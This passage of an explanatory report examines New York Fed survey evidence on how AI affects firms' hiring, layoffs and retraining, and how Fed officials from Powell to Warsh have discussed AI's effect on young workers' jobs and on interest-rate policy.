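| Hire fewer workers | not asked | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Hire more workers | 19 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Retrain workers | 53 | 35 | 47 | just over a third |

Twice in a row, firms expected far more layoffs than they later reported. The economists cautioned in 2025 that, given the first miss, the new projection of 13 percent might be too high. Firms also did less retraining than they had expected, and AI use spread further than they had planned.

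This is a loose test because the periods do not match. A forecast made in August 2025 runs to about February 2026, which is about when the six months covered by the August 2026 survey begin. A firm that held back on hiring in October 2025, as it had predicted, and hired normally from March would appear to have forecast wrongly. Because each August survey covers only the previous six months, the results also miss what firms did in the autumn and most of the winter, including any layoffs.

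Among service firms using AI, 15 percent reported hiring fewer people in 2026, well below the 23 percent of firms planning to use AI that had expected to. The forecast was closer when measured across all service firms. Only 44 percent had planned to use AI, so about 10 percent of all service firms expected to hire less, and 9 percent later reported doing so. Firms overestimated how often AI would reduce hiring where they used it and underestimated how many of them would use it, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The 2026 post reports no new forecasts.

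Executives in another survey also expected larger effects than they had seen. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), including economists from the Atlanta Fed, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firms over the past three years. On average, they predicted that it would cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent. The record of forecasts in the New York Fed's surveys is a reason for some caution about the executives' figure, though it covers only two rounds of much shorter forecasts.

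### Hiring cuts in jobs that require a degree

In 2025 the firms that had hired fewer people because of AI had mostly cut back on jobs requiring a college degree. The economists suggested that this might contribute "in some small part" to recent graduates' difficulties. In Fortune, Ma went much further, calling the finding more evidence that AI was "crushing the market for entry-level jobs". The survey cannot support that claim, because the finding rests on roughly nine firms and many jobs that require a degree are not entry-level. Firms that had hired more people because of AI also mostly added graduates, so the net effect on graduates could be small or even positive.

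The education pattern is not stable either. In 2024, most workers whom firms had laid off because of AI had at most a high school diploma, and most of the new jobs that firms planned would have required no more than that. The 2026 post breaks results down by education only for retraining.

Still, the employers' answers fit the Dallas Fed's finding that the change shows up among young people entering work and not in layoffs. In both years when the New York Fed asked about hiring and layoffs, many more service firms had held back on hiring than had laid anyone off. The survey has no information on the people those firms would otherwise have hired, so it cannot show whether they were young, found work elsewhere or are still looking.

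### What an executive can judge

The percentages count each firm once, whatever its size. Suppose nine firms each hire one AI specialist and a tenth hires 50 fewer graduates. A survey would show nine firms hiring more and one hiring fewer, although the ten together employ 41 fewer people than they otherwise would. In 2026, the share of firms hiring fewer people (15 percent) was close to the share hiring more (13 percent). The post describes the second group as "offsetting" the first, which is true of the number of firms, but the percentages don't show whether it is true of the number of jobs.

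The question about hiring is also hard to answer, because in 2026 executives had to say whether their firm had hired fewer workers than it would have without AI. A manager who leaves a post empty because sales are weak and existing staff are coping with the help of AI could reasonably answer either way. Some executives also have motives to slant their answers. The Congressional Research Service describes "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs caused by slow sales or earlier overhiring, because AI sounds innovative. It also notes that employers may play down AI's role to avoid opposition from staff or proposals to tax the technology. The New York Fed publishes only combined results, so a firm has little chance of impressing investors with its answers, but executives may repeat to the Fed what they have already said in public.

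Even an honest executive sees only the firm's own decisions. If an advertising agency loses clients because they now write their own copy with a chatbot, its president will probably report weak demand and no AI layoffs. The Congressional Research Service gives a precedent from when the BLS asked employers the reasons for mass layoffs. From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. Later research on trade linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since the first covers only layoffs that led to at least 50 claims for unemployment insurance. But much of the difference is what one would expect if firms closed or shrank because they lost sales to cheaper imports, without moving work abroad themselves.

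The New York Fed says its figures for AI use in the region are toward the high end of existing studies, and the national review by Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. The national share of service firms that held back on hiring because of AI could therefore be lower than the 9 percent in the New York Fed's survey. In a Dallas Fed regional survey that the 2025 post cites, a similar share of executives, 10 percent, said that AI had reduced their need for workers.

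### Athreya's reading

Kartik Athreya (2026), the New York Fed's research director, reviewed this evidence and the bank's studies of job postings and remote work in *AI’s Impact on Labor and Hiring*, a column published on August 5. He concluded that AI had so far done more to change the skills employers want than to eliminate jobs, and that its effects on labor and hiring had been "more muted" than the public's anxiety would suggest. The column appeared four weeks before the bank published its 2026 survey results, so it relies on the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

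To support his claim that firms "overwhelmingly intend to retrain workers rather than fire them", Athreya reprinted a chart of firms' plans from August 2024, when 53 percent of service firms planning to use AI expected to retrain staff and 12 percent expected layoffs. By the time of his column, the 2025 survey had already shown retraining at 35 percent and layoffs at 1 percent. Retraining was more common than layoffs, as he said, but firms had done less of both than they intended. The 2026 answers again support him on layoffs, but less clearly on hiring, because the share of service firms holding back on hiring because of AI has about doubled, and nobody knows how many jobs the firms that are adding staff have created.

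Athreya argued that most people earn their living from a narrow set of skills, which leaves them exposed if the value of those skills suddenly collapses. He called this a serious risk despite the small effects so far, and urged work on ways to insure people against it. He also warned that retraining programs, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income could each have unintended consequences.

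## What Fed officials say about AI and young workers' jobs

Reporters and members of Congress have also asked the officials who set interest rates about AI and young workers' jobs. Nineteen governors and Reserve Bank presidents take part in the rate-setting committee, and twelve vote at any one time. Each speaks individually, so a governor's opinion about AI is neither the committee's position nor a research finding.

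Headlines often blur three kinds of statement by Fed officials. An official may describe the data (graduates are struggling to find work), which readers can check against published figures. An official may also judge a cause (AI is part of the reason), but the research on this is still unsettled. Or an official may describe a possible future (AI could displace many workers).

### Powell's press conferences

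At a press conference on September 17, 2025, a reporter asked Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, about young Americans. Powell replied that new graduates, younger people and minorities were "having a hard time finding jobs", according to the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025). He added that few people were finding jobs and few were losing them, and did not mention AI in that answer. He gave his view of the cause in a separate answer.

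Powell discussed AI only when another reporter asked whether it was already reducing demand for labor. The Stanford payroll study and the St. Louis Fed's correlation had both appeared three weeks earlier, but he cited neither and called his view "a bit of a guess". He thought that AI was having some effect, perhaps because firms that used to hire graduates could now use AI more, but that it was "not the main thing". He noted that job creation had slowed across the economy.

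Six days later, in Rhode Island, he said "it's just gotten tough for people entering the labor force to be hired". Fortune (2025) reported that many firms were pausing hiring until they knew how tariffs, immigration policy and other changes would turn out.

After Powell's press conference on October 29, Fortune published Roytburg (2025), *Jerome Powell says the AI hiring apocalypse is real*. The headline also quotes Powell as saying that job creation was "pretty close to zero". That quote describes the number of new jobs without giving a cause, and the word "apocalypse" is Fortune's. In his opening statement that day, Powell described the labor market as "gradually cooling", according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025).

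Powell explained the arithmetic behind such figures on December 10. Official payrolls had grown by about 40,000 jobs a month since April, but the Fed thought the BLS was overcounting by about 60,000 a month, which would mean a monthly loss of about 20,000 jobs. The number of people wanting work had also almost stopped growing. In September, Powell had estimated that the economy needed between zero and 50,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. Unemployment can therefore stay fairly stable when job growth is near zero, and near-zero job growth on its own is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

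A reporter mentioned Amazon's job cuts and asked Powell how much of the job market's weakness he attributed to AI. He answered that AI was "probably part of the story" but not a big part yet, according to the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025) for December 10. This time he offered evidence, noting that large companies were announcing layoffs and hiring freezes and citing AI, yet few people were claiming unemployment insurance. Because jobs were so hard to find, a wave of layoffs should have raised both new claims and the number of people staying on benefits, but neither had risen much.

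That is a good argument about layoffs, but it does not cover young people looking for a first job. Someone with no work history generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, so firms could stop hiring beginners without claims rising. The Dallas Fed's study, published a month later, found the change among just these new entrants.

Powell nevertheless treated young people's difficulties as a reason to lower rates. In September he described younger people and minorities as "more susceptible to economic cycles" and took their rising unemployment as a sign that the whole labor market was weakening. That reasoning is weaker if AI is causing the rise in young people's unemployment.

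### Why the cause matters for interest rates

Lisa Cook, a member of the Board of Governors, told business economists in Washington on February 24, 2026, that the Fed's usual tools might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation (Cook 2026, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*).

Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more, and employers hire to meet the demand. This reduces unemployment caused by too little spending. But suppose an insurance company starts processing claims with AI and stops replacing the clerks who leave, even though its sales have not fallen. Lower rates might bring it more customers, but it could serve them with the same software. The extra spending would also raise demand in industries that would-be clerks cannot easily move into, such as construction, and could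 push up wages and prices there before many of them found work. In Cook's terms, unemployment would have risen without an increase in slack, the unused capacity that extra spending can put to work. She suggested that education and workforce policy might help more.

Cook was describing a particular case, a productivity boom in which unemployment rises while the economy keeps growing. She also described a trade-off with inflation and left a role for monetary policy. The CPA Practice Advisor headline *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* includes her "may" but doesn't mention inflation. In the discussion after her speech, Cook said AI's effects might take five to ten years to show up in national productivity figures.

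Cook said there was evidence that the transition to AI had begun, though it was too soon to see the effects in the economy as a whole. She cited lower demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates "at a time when some employers are deploying AI" for entry-level tasks. Her claim about coders is somewhat stronger than Crane and Soto's finding that coder employment is still growing, but more slowly. Her point about graduates doesn't establish that AI caused their higher unemployment. She contrasted both points with an overall unemployment rate of 4.3 percent and few layoffs. She spoke about AI and the economy again in May at Stanford and in September at Oakland Tech Week.

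A week before Cook's Washington speech, two of her colleagues had described uncertainty about AI's use and effects. Governor Michael Barr set out three possible futures, ranging from a complete stall to adoption so rapid that it severely damages the job market, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). He said surveys of businesses may understate current AI use because some employees use it without telling their managers, but most firms using AI were still experimenting and some had given up, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a reprint of the speech. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in the bank's *The AI Moment* that most studies of economy-wide productivity had found little sign of a significant AI effect.

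Productivity can grow for reasons other than AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president, Alberto Musalem, said that productivity growth was a broader topic than AI. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, has said that the strong growth in productivity predates the gains from AI adoption, according to Newsquawk. Strong growth alongside high graduate unemployment would therefore not be enough to show that the economy was in the situation Cook described.

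The committee also has to set rates before anyone knows how much of a rise in unemployment is permanent. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president John Williams (2026) called understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face. He included the natural rate of unemployment among his examples of what can shift. If officials mistake a permanent change for weak demand, they will keep rates too low and feed inflation, while blaming AI for an ordinary slowdown will leave people out of work whom lower rates could have helped.

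### Warsh and his task forces

Warsh became chair in May 2026. After his first meeting, on June 17, he announced five task forces to review how the Fed works, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). Two of them relate to AI and jobs. One is examining the Fed's reliance on existing data sources. It could take up the CPS's weaknesses in this area, such as classifying unemployed people by their last job.

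The other, on productivity and jobs, is to assess how AI and other new technologies affect the economy and what that means for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. Its three leaders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive who runs Xbox. All three have professional ties to companies that build AI or invest in it, which gives them knowledge the Fed lacks but also an interest in how the public sees the technology. The task forces can only propose next steps, and Warsh has said their recommendations will not affect current rate decisions.

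Warsh (2026), in *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, discussed AI before a House committee on July 14. FedScoop reported that he told one member there would be "more labor" and "more wages", but only if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies. But he immediately added that this shock was probably more significant than those.

Warsh (2026) gave his fullest account of the labor market in *In Our Time*, on August 28 at Jackson Hole, the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Wyoming. He asked whether the use of AI would complement labor or compete with it, and left the question open. He judged the labor market to be consistent with full employment, with unemployment at 4.1 percent and claims for unemployment insurance near their lowest level in decades. He said there are always "areas of concern" and gave recent graduates as an example.

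Warsh also offered an explanation for low turnover unrelated to AI. He argued that so many workers and employers found new matches after the pandemic that fewer of them now need to change. He presented this as his own view and cited no study. His explanation could help account for why beginners face few vacancies, but not why their employment has weakened most in occupations exposed to AI.

Powell had counted young people's difficulties as a reason for lower rates. Warsh mentioned them briefly and said the Fed should focus mainly on prices. Much of the difference comes from inflation, which was 3.7 percent when Warsh spoke, above the Fed's 2 percent target. In September 2025, the measure Powell cited, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.9 percent.

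In mid-October, Warsh said that AI could raise productivity considerably over the medium term but that the transition might be uncertain for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026). At an October 28 press conference, he wondered whether a "productivity miracle" was coming or the change would be slow. He listed AI's near-term effect on jobs among the questions for a task force conference in November, according to Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026).

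### The three scenarios of November 16

Warsh opened that conference in San Francisco with a speech about "SI", short for super intelligence. The term usually means a system far more capable than any human, but here it means AI. President Trump had signed an executive order about two months earlier telling federal agencies to use the term. Older Fed documents use the term "AI", as does the title of the review that Carollo and colleagues at the Board published four days before the speech.

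Warsh described three possible outcomes, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes at length:

- Productivity rises, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy grows faster than its long-run average while staying close to full employment.
- Growth is again above average, but automation displaces some workers, who cannot easily move to new jobs, and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment.
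- AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows, with "a more notable rise in unemployment". It eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

He called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Board staff had begun to produce them with simplified models, and that Warsh said many others were possible, probably including the one that would prove most accurate. *美联储主席谈AI三种结局* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, turned the second scenario into "mass unemployment" in its headline.

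The second scenario is close to the case Cook described, in which rate cuts would raise employment less and inflation more. The third is a fall in demand, which lower rates are designed to counter. Warsh's wording implies that unemployment could rise more if AI fails than if it succeeds. Fortune (2026) reported that Barr, by contrast, expected a bust to shift the main risk from the labor market to the financial sector, and estimated that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. The two accounts are compatible, since losses at lenders and investors can later lead to job losses elsewhere.

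Officials disagree about what AI means for interest rates, even apart from its effect on jobs. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates. On November 13, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions* (2026) that permanently faster productivity growth could push rates up by making firms want to borrow and invest more. Cook had suggested in February that spending on data centers and chips might already have raised the neutral rate, the level that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. She thought this could reverse once the productivity gains arrived, or if more income went to well-off consumers.

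Many committee members believe that building data centers is currently driving up the prices of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, for the Associated Press, reports that after inflation accelerated in October, many members signaled support for further rate increases, possibly as early as December. Higher rates would tend to reduce hiring, which would hurt people looking for a first job whether or not AI caused their difficulties.

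Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent when Cook spoke in February to 4.0 percent in November 2026. That is only about 0.4 points above its level when ChatGPT appeared, which is strong evidence that AI has not already caused mass unemployment. The national rate is much less informative about young workers, because people aged 20 to 24 make up so little of the labor force that even a two-point rise in their unemployment rate would add less than 0.2 points to it. A small improvement among older workers would hide that increase.
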